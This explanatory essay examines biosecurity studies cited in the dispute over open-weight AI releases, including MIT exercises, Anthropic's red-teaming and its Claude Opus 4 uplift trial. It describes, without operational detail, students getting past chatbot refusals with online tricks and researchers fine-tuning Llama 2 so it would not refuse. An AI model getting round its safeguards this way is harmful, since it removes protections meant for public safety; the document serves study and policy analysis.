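# Biosecurity Evidence in the Dispute over Releasing Open-Weight AI Models

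## Open weights, biological misuse and what a study would have to show

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its trained parameters, so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Since 2023, people who want limits on such releases have argued that the models could help someone build a biological weapon, citing studies in which volunteers or experts questioned chatbots about dangerous pathogens. Critics reply that the early studies could not have shown what policy papers said they did, and that one philanthropic funder paid for much of the work.

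Neither side has changed its position. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. Days later Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose models are closed, published a post doubting that open weights make safeguards easier to develop.

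### Hosted models and downloaded ones

A model's weights are numbers that the developer adjusts during training and that determine the model's output for a given input. A large model has billions of them. The weights and the code that runs them are together a working copy of the model.

Most people who use a chatbot never handle its weights. They send text to a company's servers and get text back, and the company can monitor the traffic, block requests, close accounts and change the model. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, compared the model to a helper, telling CBS News that some companies control every interaction with it while others let the customer take it home.

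*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), describes the benefits and risks of letting users download a model's weights. Users can adapt the model by fine-tuning, which means further training on a small dataset to change how it behaves. This takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from nothing. Users can also run the model on their own machines, so a hospital or bank need not send confidential data to anyone else. These same abilities create risks, because the developer cannot see what people do with the model, and anyone who holds the weights can remove its safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block dangerous requests.

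The developer also cannot take a release back. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the weights can still share them. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party could control it. Takedown requests have some effect on very large models, because their users tend to need commercial data centres, but much less on a model that runs on a desktop computer.

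Open-weight and closed models differ in degree. Users also trick hosted models into giving forbidden answers, as NTIA acknowledged, but the company can respond. Some arrangements fall in between, such as giving the weights only to vetted researchers or widening access in steps.

A company that learns its hosted model gives too much help to malicious users can quickly withdraw it. Released weights cannot be recalled, so evidence about an open-weight model's risks is most useful before release. For this reason, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting safety tests, singles out open-weight releases as a case where good reporting is especially important. But researchers mostly study models that have already been released. NTIA warned that evidence strong enough to justify a restriction might arrive only after someone had released a model with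 the capability in question. Anyone arguing for restrictions therefore has to rely partly on forecasts, and much of the dispute over the early studies is about how far an experiment on a weak model supports a claim about a stronger one.

### The stages of an attack

Information is only the first stage of a biological attack. The attacker must then get materials, make and test the agent in a laboratory, produce it in quantity and in a usable form, and release it. Steph Guerra, a molecular biologist who leads work on AI and biotechnology at the research institute RAND, described much the same path in an interview that RAND published in October 2026. She said that getting information out of a model is "one small step" and that there are technical, operational and motivational barriers along the whole path.

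A chatbot that only answers questions can contribute only advice at any stage. It helps most directly with information, because it can explain a technical paper to someone who could not understand it alone, combine sources, and answer follow-up questions that a search engine would not. It cannot supply materials, and it cannot produce or release anything, though it could help someone plan production and release.

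How much AI models help with laboratory work is disputed. Much of the skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing and find hard to write down, so a model trained mainly on text might be expected to offer little of it. But many beginners lack a patient adviser who can suggest why an experiment failed, and a model might fill that role. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, treats the interaction between person, model and equipment as a likely point of failure and a possible place to control the risk.

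How much a model helps depends on who is using it. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, lone actors gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting, and are still held back by their lack of expertise and by the physical work. An organised group can do more with the same information because it can pool skills and facilities. A state programme may gain the least relative to what it already has, but even a modest improvement there could matter more in absolute terms. A result for one kind of actor is therefore weak evidence about the others, and most of the public argument over open weights concerns lone actors with some education and no laboratory team.

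### Substitution and bottleneck

In 2023 the blogger 1a3orn audited the biosecurity citations in a policy paper on open models, in an essay called *Propaganda or Science*. The essay first sets out, in two questions, what evidence for restricting the models would have to establish. These questions are a good test for every study in the dispute, whatever one thinks of the audit.

A study would have to show that the model provides help people could not easily get elsewhere, a test 1a3orn called the "Principle of Substitution". If people can use another source with only a little inconvenience, the model adds nothing to the danger. For example, stopping a chatbot from explaining gunpowder would achieve nothing, because an encyclopedia, a textbook or even a novel can explain it.

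A study would also have to show that what stops attackers is lack of the help a model would give them, which 1a3orn called the "Blocker Principle". Most people probably can't build an atomic bomb because they lack refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave physics textbooks alone. Similarly, if knowledge made up 0.1% of the difficulty of making a biological weapon, a model that supplied all of it would remove only that 0.1%. 1a3orn cited a paper by a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, then a research centre at Oxford, which argued that developing a working weapon is a far greater obstacle than the basic knowledge. NTIA later made a similar point more cautiously, saying that information about design "may not be the highest barrier" because someone still needs expertise and equipment to physically make the agent.

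Both questions are harder to answer than they look. The answer on substitution depends on what counts as a little inconvenience. A beginner, who is the person at issue, might not find in a month what an expert can find in an afternoon. Even if a fact is on the internet, the people who would misuse it may not be able to find it, recognise it and combine it with the rest.

The 0.1% figure also oversimplifies the bottleneck. The hours and money an attack requires add up across its stages, but the chances of success multiply. If every stage has to succeed, doubling the chance of success at the information stage doubles the chance that the whole attack succeeds, however hard the other stages are. Twice a minute chance is still minute, and whether it should worry anyone depends on the harm an attack would do. 1a3orn used the 2001 anthrax attacks, which killed five people, as a yardstick and argued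 that faster cures for several cancers could outweigh even a hundred such attacks. The comparison comes out differently for a pandemic agent, a pathogen able to spread widely among people, which is what most advocates of restriction have in mind.

### Uplift and how to measure it

Researchers try to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they would otherwise have. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) identifies those resources as publicly available research and tools, such as web search, the open literature and community forums. A chatbot that gives a correct and alarming answer has shown knowledge, but it may provide no uplift if people could do just as well with those resources.

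In practice, usage of "uplift" is looser than this. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) argues that leading organisations define the term in conflicting ways, and that OpenAI, when it used the word at all, meant a change in performance from one model version to the next. The word also implies that AI helps. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, call "human uplift study" a misnomer because some of these studies find that people do no better with AI.

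To measure uplift, a researcher needs an internet-only group, whose members attempt the same task with web access but no AI model. Assigning participants randomly makes it less likely that the keener or better-trained volunteers all end up with the chatbot. Even then, members of the internet-only group may secretly use a chatbot, which would tend to hide any real difference. And as AI tools spread through everyday work, it becomes less clear what "the resources they would otherwise have" should include. Paskov and colleagues heard about this difficulty in interviews with 16 practitioners.

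Suppose a researcher gives 40 people a planning exercise and has a judge mark each answer adequate or inadequate. Twenty people use only the internet, and the other 20 use the internet and a chatbot. Four people in the first group produce adequate answers, compared with eight in the second.

Eight of the 20 people in the chatbot group succeeded. Without the internet-only group for comparison, no reader could tell whether the chatbot had helped. With it, the success rate appears to have doubled, from 20% to 40%, but the groups are small. Even if the chatbot made no difference, luck would produce a gap of four or more successes, in either direction, in over a fifth of such trials. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant only if luck would produce one at least as large less than a twentieth of the time. This trial falls well short of that threshold, so the researcher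 reports a null result, a finding of no statistically significant difference.

That result does not show that the chatbot doesn't help. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers of scientific papers, explains that a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect, that the study was too small to detect a real one, or that the data are ambiguous. In *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that the conventional test can provide evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. One remedy he recommends is to report a confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data. In the invented trial, the interval runs from about 8 percentage points worse with the chatbot to about 48 points better. A policymaker who saw that range would not conclude that the model was either safe or dangerous.

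Statistical power is the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If the chatbot truly doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, a trial with 20 people in each group would reach significance less than one time in three. Raising that chance to 80%, a common target, would take more than 80 people in each group. Detecting a smaller effect would take many more. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* proposes a stricter threshold for novel causal claims, which would increase the number further because chance alone would have to produce the result less than once in 200 trials.

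Real studies are often smaller than one would like. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, in biology and other fields, which had from under 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. A study that split 110 people into two equal groups would detect the doubling in the invented example about six times in ten.

Adding participants would not solve every problem. Scores for written plans do not show whether a better plan would lead to a working weapon, which again depends on what the bottleneck is. Volunteers also differ from attackers, and most of the studies in that survey used convenience samples recruited through partner organisations, social media or targeted outreach.

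### The setting in 2023

On 18 July 2023 Meta released Llama 2, a family of language models, with its weights, free for research and commercial use. Researchers had already made more than 100,000 requests for access to its predecessor. Meta (2023) argued that openness was also safer, because a generation of developers could stress-test the models and fix problems quickly. The company had red-teamed Llama 2, which means having people act as attackers to test a system, and had hired outside testers to do the same.

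By then, governments were considering rules for advanced models. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order on AI that asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. That request led to the NTIA report. The dangerous abilities listed in the order's definition of a "dual-use foundation model" included substantially lowering the barrier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use biological and other unconventional weapons. That same month, researchers at MIT circulated a paper on a hackathon in which participants questioned Llama 2 about how to obtain a pandemic agent.

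## Two MIT exercises without an internet-only group

That hackathon was the second such exercise at MIT in 2023. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the MIT Media Lab who also worked at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, conceived the first, a classroom session, and helped conceive the second. In both, people spent one to three hours asking chatbots how to obtain a virus that might cause a pandemic. Neither exercise had an internet-only group.

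### The classroom exercise

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) describes one session of an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Students with no technical background in the life sciences, along with some instructors, split into three groups of three or four. Anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences sat out. Each group had an hour and one computer for questioning chatbots. They could ask GPT-4 up to 25 questions and could also use a range of other chatbots, a few of them open-source. Students could also use search engines on their own devices. Their task was to get the chatbots to walk them through conceiving, designing and acquiring an agent likely to cause a pandemic.

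The chatbots named four known viruses as candidates. They outlined the laboratory method scientists use to make such viruses, pointed students to published protocols, and gave advice on getting materials and making up for missing skills. Two of the three groups met some refusals but got past them with tricks they had found online. The third group met none.

At the end of the hour, each group reported what it had learned and how hard it had been to get answers. The authors based the paper on those reports. They judged that the chatbots had mostly pointed to the protocols an expert would have chosen but had missed an essential requirement for making one of the viruses.

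The abstract says the results suggest that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified". The last clause is an important condition. The authors thought none of the four viruses was especially likely to cause a deliberate pandemic, and wrote that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing one, "certainly not in the course of an hour". They attributed this mainly to gaps in public knowledge about which viruses would spread, and less to weaknesses in the chatbots. The exercise could not test that explanation because the students ran out of time before they could ask for help with following a protocol, and nobody tried laboratory work.

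Soice and colleagues were open about most of these limits. They called the work a "qualitative classroom exercise" with no detailed records and no replication beyond the use of three groups. They published because they found the results worrying and thought describing them carried little risk. The Decoder's *Chatbots allow people with no lab training to create pandemic viruses* wrongly called the exercise a field study and credited it to "Cambridge and Harvard Universities", although it took place at MIT, which is in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Despite the article's title, nobody in the class created a virus.

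1a3orn objected in *Propaganda or Science* that the paper never discusses how much of the information an ignorant person could have found online. After a few Google searches, 1a3orn believed most of the alarming material was easy to find. The objection is sound, but the searches prove little, because someone who has just read the paper knows what to look for, unlike a beginner. A fair test would have given similar students the same hour and the same task with only a search engine.

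The exercise is also weak evidence about open weights in particular, because most of the chatbots the paper names were hosted models that ran on company servers. If those gave the students what they wanted, a ban on releasing weights would not have stopped them. The paper proposed other remedies. It recommended that outside experts test large models before the public can use them, that DNA suppliers screen every order, and that developers leave the most dangerous publications out of the training data. It estimated that removing under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main database of biomedical literature, would eliminate nearly all of the risk. Writers on open models still soon cited the exercise, including in the policy paper that 1a3orn audited.

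### The hackathon

The second exercise did concern open weights. Anjali Gopal, Nathan Helm-Burger and seven colleagues, including Esvelt, described it in October 2023 in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They recruited 17 people with college- to graduate-level knowledge of biology and gave them one to three hours to find out how to obtain and release a historical pandemic virus.

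Each participant had two versions of Llama-2-70B, the largest model in Meta's Llama 2 family. One was the ordinary version with its safeguards in place. The researchers had fine-tuned the other, which they called "Spicy", so that it would not refuse. Participants were to make their pretended bad intentions as plain as possible, ask both versions their questions, and use either answer to decide what to ask next. They could search the web for papers and other material that a chatbot had suggested but could not supply.

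To score the results, the authors had privately worked out several feasible routes to the virus from publications and online sources. They made a checklist of the key information each step required and compared the participants' chat logs with it.

Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instructions closely. The ordinary model usually refused malicious requests, and the altered one usually answered. Nobody obtained everything on the checklist for any route, although one came close. The model also made things up, including citations and scientific facts, and participants wasted a lot of time on its mistakes.

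When participants had failed to get a key piece of information, the authors questioned the altered model themselves to see whether it could provide it. They reported that the model could take someone along the easiest route in 30 minutes "if that user can recognize and ignore inaccurate responses". That is a large condition, because a person who can tell which of a chatbot's statements about virology are false already has much of the knowledge the chatbot is supposed to provide. The authors' questioning therefore shows what information was in the model, but the participants' logs are better evidence of what someone without the answers would get out of it.

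The logs are weak evidence either way. None of the 17 users obtained everything, but that does not show that Llama 2 was harmless. Even if one user in ten could have obtained everything, a group of 17 would include no complete success about one time in six.

The authors picked a virus that they thought unlikely to spread today. Soice and colleagues had explained, when the same virus came up in the classroom, that people now carry some immunity to it because its descendants still circulate. This made the exercise safer to run and publish, since a reader who managed to repeat the work would most likely not cause a pandemic. Even so, Soice and colleagues had calculated that releasing this virus would kill a million people in expectation if it had a 5% chance of causing a pandemic at a tenth of its historical death rate, which implies 20 million deaths if the pandemic happened.

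The choice also limits what the exercise can show, because participants came close to a plan for obtaining a virus that would probably not start a pandemic. The "access" in the paper's title depends on someone identifying a virus that would start one.

Outsiders cannot check the scoring because the authors withheld the checklist and most of the chat logs as information hazards (true information whose publication could help someone cause harm). They offered to consider requests for a larger selection of the logs. A SecureBio employee who commented on *Propaganda or Science* said that people in the field hold their views partly because of evidence they cannot share, and admitted that someone misled by such evidence "is still wrong". 1a3orn replied that an organisation that wants laws passed because of secret information has to be above reproach in the reasoning it does show. Secrecy was probably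 right, since a published checklist would have been a partial guide. But the abstract says some participants received "nearly all" of the key information, and readers have to trust that this phrase means what it appears to mean.

### The inference from Llama 2 to future models

The paper's conclusion concerns models that did not yet exist. In the revised abstract, the authors infer that publishing the weights of stronger models in future will spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" those models are. They even wrote that current models had arguably not yet reached the point at which releasing them did more harm than good. To get from 17 people and Llama 2 to that conclusion, one needs roughly these premises:

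1. Anyone who has a future model's weights will be able to remove its safeguards. The authors did this, cheaply, to one model.
2. The altered model will share what it knows with people who openly intend harm. The hackathon tested this directly, and Llama-2-70B mostly did.
3. Future models will know more than Llama 2 and make fewer mistakes. The hackathon used a single model, so it could not show a trend.
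4. A malicious person will get further with such a model than with the internet and hosted chatbots. Without an internet-only group, the hackathon could not test this.
5. People who have the information will be able to make and release the virus. Nobody attempted any practical step.
6. Someone will identify a virus that would spread widely today, and someone else will want to use it. The authors deliberately chose a virus that did not meet this description.

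The evidence is strongest for the claim about safeguards. Jeff Kaufman, a colleague of the authors at SecureBio, wrote in *Public Weights?* (2023) that it seemed unclear which of two claims the paper was making. The first was that publishing weights lets other people remove the safeguards, which he thought the paper demonstrated "pretty well". The second was that current models without safeguards already help people get the key information for causing a pandemic. For that claim, he wanted to see a follow-up with a control group that had no language model.

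Even on safeguards, the experiment was too narrow to support the phrase "no matter how robustly safeguarded." Llama 2's safeguards came from training the model to refuse, and the authors showed that more training could undo this. Someone might devise a safeguard that survives fine-tuning, and a model that never learned the dangerous material could reveal little even if its refusals were removed. Other researchers have since tested altered versions of much newer models.

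The prediction that models would improve was reasonable, though the hackathon provided little evidence for it. *Public Weights?* pointed out that GPT-4 was already significantly better than Llama 2 and expected very good public models within a few years. Open-weight models have improved enormously since then. The hackathon could have tested a small part of the prediction in 2023 by comparing Llama 2 models of different sizes, which Meta had already released. If participants had got further with the larger ones, that would have been some evidence of a trend, although one family of models is an uncertain guide to the next generation.

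One of the authors defended the extrapolation in a comment on *Propaganda or Science*, arguing that language models are useful because they act as cheap experts, not merely as stores of information. When the author first joined a synthetic biology laboratory, they mostly needed the kind of help a senior graduate student gives, such as how to check whether a step in an experiment had worked. A chatbot, the author said, could now give that help. The author also asked people confident that models would not help with biological weapons whether they would bet on models having roughly zero effect on pharmaceutical or general biology research over the next three to ten years. The author argued that anyone who would refuse the bet should explain why weapons research is different.

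This is a good argument against complete dismissal. The same biological knowledge serves medicine and weapons, so a model that helps a beginner with one will probably help with the other. But the argument doesn't establish how much a model would help, or whether it would help at the stage where attackers get stuck. 1a3orn accepted that models might speed up laboratory work generically, as spreadsheets do, but thought the world would probably be better off if everyone's work, including terrorists', sped up by 40%. Like 1a3orn's comparison with the anthrax attacks, that answer is far less reassuring for a pandemic agent.

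1a3orn's stronger reply was that a hosted chatbot will answer a question that is innocent in itself, such as whether an experiment has worked. If the danger lies in questions like that, restricting open weights leaves most of it in place. The argument concerns marginal risk, the risk a released model adds to what existing technology, including the internet and closed models, already allows.

The hackathon compared an unrestricted model with a safeguarded one, but its design probably exaggerated the difference. Participants had to say that they meant harm, and the ordinary Llama 2 was most likely to refuse that kind of request. A real attacker could lie. In the classroom a few months earlier, students had met only occasional refusals from a set of chatbots that included the best hosted models of the time. Companies have more ways to respond than they did then, and they can watch for suspicious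 patterns of use, so the gap between hosted and released models, which the hackathon could not measure, may be wider now.

### Ease of access and the missing comparison

The authors expected the objection that people could find the same information elsewhere. They claimed that current models, and especially future ones, help people judge quickly whether an idea is feasible by explaining complicated subjects and giving advice across many fields, not that models provide information that is "otherwise unattainable". The first version of the paper says, "Ease and apparent feasibility impact behavior." People routinely ask chatbots for things they could look up, because asking is easier.

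That is plausible, because small inconveniences put people off. Someone who learns in an afternoon that a project looks possible is more likely to begin it than someone who gives up after a week of confusing papers. Another author made the same argument to a critic online, saying that a couple of hours with an unrestricted model might persuade more people to attempt an attack.

1a3orn replied with a parody. If nobody had invented good web search until 2020, worried biologists could have written the same paragraph about Google, saying that search engines reveal nothing that isn't in printed journals but make everything easier to find. Few people would have concluded that governments should outlaw search engines. The parody shows that greater ease alone doesn't justify a restriction, since nearly every useful information technology makes some harmful project easier. But the extra ease may not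 always be small, and a patient expert tutor might make a much bigger difference than a search engine did, or a smaller one.

Researchers can also measure ease. They could have given a second group the same task with only the web, and compared how long people took, how much of the checklist they completed and how feasible they thought the project was afterwards. The authors' answer therefore makes an internet-only group more important, because a claim about ease is comparative. Without that group, the hackathon could not meet 1a3orn's substitution test.

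The measure of success would also have mattered. If the exercise had included another 17 people with only web access, and none of them had obtained everything, at least five of the 17 chatbot users would have had to do so for the difference to be statistically significant. None did, so an internet-only group of any size could not have revealed uplift on that all-or-nothing measure. Partial scores might have revealed some.

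People close to the work disagreed about what a comparison with an internet-only group would have found. In *Public Weights?* Kaufman guessed that a group without a language model would have done "quite a bit worse", because the model was useful for pulling information together. He reported that a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes, gave this only a 17% chance.

The author who commented on *Propaganda or Science* conceded the main point, agreeing that without a comparison with Google, the claim that current open models significantly increase the risk of bioterrorism by non-experts "does not follow from the paper". The author said that such a comparison would have made the paper substantially more rigorous, and that the team had discussed one beforehand but "for various reasons, decided against it". The author maintained that the argument about future models still stood and said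 the team was considering adding a control group after the fact.

1a3orn had also asked why the experiment was needed if the conclusion rested on a forecast. The same author called this "not an unreasonable criticism" and said that the team could perhaps have made its case without a hackathon. But policymakers might have found the point less clear, the author said, if the paper had reported only that experts who already knew how to acquire pathogens had got a model to explain it to them. By this account, the hackathon was partly a demonstration. It showed vividly that a developer's safeguards do not constrain people who download the model, but a demonstration written up as a study, with participants and a scoring system, can easily be mistaken for a measurement of risk.

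*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a much later study of how much models help beginners, cites the paper.

### What changed in the second version

The authors posted a revised version on 1 November 2023, within days of the first. Some of the changes made it clearer that the argument was about later models. The first abstract had warned about releasing the weights of "advanced foundation models" (large general-purpose models that others can adapt), and the revision changed this to "future, more capable" models. One author had told a critic that the team would revise the paper because it had not made this distinction clear enough.

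Another change caused more argument. The authors had stopped the altered model from refusing and had also trained it on openly available virology papers. Critics, including 1a3orn, objected that the first version blamed the model for dangerous information that might have come from those papers. According to *Propaganda or Science*, the second version says that the model learned nothing from the virology papers and behaved much like one that had only lost its safeguards.

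1a3orn complained that the authors gave no reason for believing this. The paper reports no experiment comparing a model with the extra training to one without it, which would be the obvious test. The authors had worked with the models for weeks and may have had good informal grounds, since a short round of fine-tuning often changes a model's manner more than its knowledge. But readers cannot tell whether they did, and 1a3orn took the edit as a way to avoid a criticism rather than answer it.

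The extra training makes it harder to tell from the result what Llama 2 itself contained. It matters less for judging what somebody could do with released weights, because an attacker could train the model on the same papers. However, the stronger the effect of the papers, the more the result should be attributed to the published literature, which anyone could also search without a model.

1a3orn pointed out that if the revised claim is right and training on virology papers adds little to a model's skill, a developer could leave virology out of the original training data and release the weights without much worry that someone would add it later. This is close to what Esvelt and his co-authors had recommended after the classroom exercise, but it conflicts with the hackathon paper's statement that avoiding the spread of weights is "the only way" to prevent AI from being misused to cause mass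 harm. The hackathon does not settle the matter, because even if one brief round of extra training failed to teach a model much, a determined group with more data and computing power might succeed.

### Catastrophe liability and compulsory insurance

The paper proposed changing who pays if something goes wrong, though statements like that one led some readers to take it as a call to ban open models. The authors argued that ordinary liability law would not hold the developer responsible. Under the European Union's AI Act, then still in draft, a court would probably assign liability to the unknown person who had removed the safeguards and passed the altered model on, and that person could not pay for the damage from a pandemic.

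They recommended that a developer who releases a model's weights should be liable for any catastrophe the model helps to cause, whoever causes it. Lawmakers would set a threshold of deaths or economic damage, perhaps a fraction of the toll of Covid-19, below which the rule would not apply. The rule would cover only foreseeable catastrophes, so a claimant would need evidence that the risk was known. It would also cover leaked or stolen weights, which would give companies with closed models a reason to guard theirs. They took the idea from nuclear power, where a plant's owner is liable for the damage it causes regardless of fault, and suggested that lawmakers might cap the liability, as American law does for nuclear accidents.

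Developers who release weights would have to carry insurance against such claims or face severe criminal penalties. Insurers would want outside experts to test each model, since a thorough test would reduce their uncertainty and allow a lower premium. A model with no feasible path to catastrophe would cost nothing extra to insure. The authors liked this because the government would not have to decide which models were safe or specify the tests. Some readers of *Propaganda or Science* who doubted the case for a ban found the proposal more reasonable for the same reason.

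1a3orn thought requiring insurance would amount to a ban anyway. If the American government had demanded catastrophe insurance for open-source software in 1995, 1a3orn argued, developers would have released almost none of it, because someone who gives a program away has no revenue to pay a premium. Another commenter worried that buying insurance would attract lawsuits, because it would suggest that the developer knew of a risk and guarantee that there was money to win.

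Whether the scheme would work as a price or as a ban depends largely on how well insurers could estimate the risk. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and releasing a certain model raises the chance of one by 1 in 100,000 a year. A premium that just covered the expected loss would be $10 million a year. If the insurer could narrow the added risk only to between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the fair premium would lie between $1 million and $100 million, and a cautious insurer would charge near the top of that range or refuse cover. To narrow the range, an insurer would have to know how much further people get with the model than without it.

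## What AI developers reported from their own tests and users

AI companies are better placed than outsiders to assess a model's biosecurity risks, because they can test it before release, switch off its safeguards and see what customers do with it. Anthropic reported on such tests in July 2023, three months before the hackathon paper, but published its conclusions with almost none of the evidence.

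### The claims of July 2023

Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours questioning Anthropic's model Claude about topics such as how to design and acquire biological weapons. *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (Anthropic, 2023) explains that they worked through a private interface, without the monitoring that covers the public version, and learned to get past the model's refusals. Matsakis (2023) reported in *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* that Anthropic had hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific for this work.

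In Anthropic's tests, Claude gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers often in some areas but rarely in most, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone and do things they otherwise couldn't. It called both effects "likely small today" but growing fast, and worried that the danger would become real in two to three years.

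Anthropic's chief executive had given the same message to a Senate subcommittee the day before. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, said that some steps in causing biological harm require knowledge that isn't on Google or in textbooks, and that current models could supply part of it, "incompletely and unreliably". Extending the trend by two to three years, he saw a substantial risk that models would supply all the missing pieces unless suitable safeguards were in place by then. The sentence Fox News quoted from his spoken version of the forecast does not include the condition about safeguards.

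Anthropic reported how long the experts had worked and what it concluded from the results. It did not publish the experts' questions, how often Claude was right or how large a "small" effect was, although it said it had developed quantitative tests. In *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn asked whether the experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information online, and whether textbooks or journal subscriptions would have served as well. Anthropic's post suggests they had not done the online search, because it lists measuring the speed-up against a search engine among the experiments the company still wanted to run. The claim that Claude beat the internet was therefore apparently based on judgement rather than measurement.

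It was still expert judgement, which 1a3orn accepted as "more than zero evidence" and rated above the published experiments. Rocco Casagrande, Gryphon's managing director, told Matsakis that the models were much better at science than he had expected. In the same article Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former scientists from the American and Soviet weapons programmes, said that every stage of such work needs different specialists and that a model cannot replace their hands-on experience. Both could be right, since Casagrande was talking about the models' knowledge rather than the obstacles weapons makers face.

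### Hidden evidence and the case for new laws

Anthropic withheld the details because it considered them highly sensitive. An attacker could use a list of the questions Claude answered well to learn where a chatbot is worth consulting, and could use a list of its mistakes to avoid them. The company instead briefed government officials and other laboratories, and Amodei offered a private briefing to any senator who wanted one. He said all the officials and research institutes that had seen the results found them disquieting.

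Amodei was also asking for legislation, including safety tests that new models would have to pass before release. 1a3orn's demand that anyone seeking laws based on secret evidence be above reproach therefore applied to Anthropic as much as to the MIT group. In the comments on *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn said that such an organisation should explain how it thinks models add to the risk, say what evidence would show that they don't, and work with critics it trusts and pay them for it.

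The SecureBio employee who had defended secrecy doubted that the situation was unusual, because laws on spying and nuclear secrets often rest on what intelligence agencies know. Another commenter argued that a government can invent secret evidence, citing Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction.

The comparison with intelligence agencies supports keeping dangerous facts secret, but legislators can question an agency's evidence under rules the agency doesn't write. A private briefing from the company that did the research and sells the product is a weaker check. Much of what critics wanted to know would not have helped anyone build a weapon, such as the number of people in a test, whether it had an internet-only group, and each group's average score. If Anthropic had no such scores in 2023, it could have said so. The SecureBio employee agreed that researchers could make progress on more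 thorough risk evaluations reasonably safely.

### The Claude Opus 4 trial

In March 2025, Anthropic described a small controlled study in which its latest model gave novices some uplift, although even the best plan by a participant using the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. It published numbers in May, when it released Claude Opus 4 with a system card, the report a developer issues on a new model's abilities and risks.

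The card describes a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Anthropic hired the participants through two contracting firms, and the consultancy Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed list of the steps involved.

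The internet-only group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%, or 2.53 times as much, and people with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, or 1.7 times as much. The ratio for an earlier model was 1.53 on the same marking scheme. Every participant, with or without Claude, made at least one critical error.

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would increase it significantly. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic thought it was too close to rule out the danger. That was sensible, because a ratio from groups this small is very imprecise. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been nearly 2.9 with the same plans from the Opus 4 group.

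The card gives each of the two averages a margin of 13 percentage points without defining it. If the margin describes the spread among participants, chance would very rarely produce a gap as wide as the one between 25% and 63%, so Opus 4 probably did help people write better plans. But the true ratio could then lie anywhere from a little under 2 to about 4, with 2.8 in the middle of that range. The result could not have reached the upper threshold, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as much.

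This was still a far better test than the exercises at MIT, mainly because it had an internet-only group. The card calls the trial controlled but does not mention random assignment or whether Deloitte's markers knew who had used Claude. Anthropic also measured success against the tools people had in 2023. This is a reasonable way to track how much AI as a whole has changed the danger, but it does not measure the marginal risk of one more model when others already exist.

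Other tests in the card were less consistent. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned the model for three days and saw substantially more risk in some parts of the path to a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many real attackers. On 33 questions about biological weapons, Opus 4 beat human experts on 17, one fewer than its predecessors and well short of Anthropic's threshold of 27. Anthropic admitted in the card that it did not know how uplift on a test translates into real-world uplift. Soon after the launch, Ho and Berg (2025) took up the broader question in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*.

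The company kept some thresholds and results secret but shared its full assessment with outside testers. Few of its competitors had published anything comparable. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a comparison of seven developers, listed a trial of this kind only for Anthropic and none for OpenAI, which had published a randomised test of GPT-4 the year before.

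### Precautionary ratings

When Opus 4 came out, Perrigo explained in *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* that Anthropic had promised since 2023 not to release certain models until it had safeguards to match. The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use a biological or similar weapon. Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed this threshold, so it released the model with the stricter protections required for models that had.

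OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 when it launched ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a computer to carry out tasks. It rated the system "High" for biology and chemistry, its level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and gave the rating as a precaution.

People who cite these ratings should call them precautionary, because they mean that a company could not rule out a danger, which is a much weaker claim than that it found one. A precautionary rating is the right basis for deciding on safeguards that impose little burden and that the company can later relax. A ban on releasing weights is more burdensome, and a government that wants one needs to know how likely the danger is.

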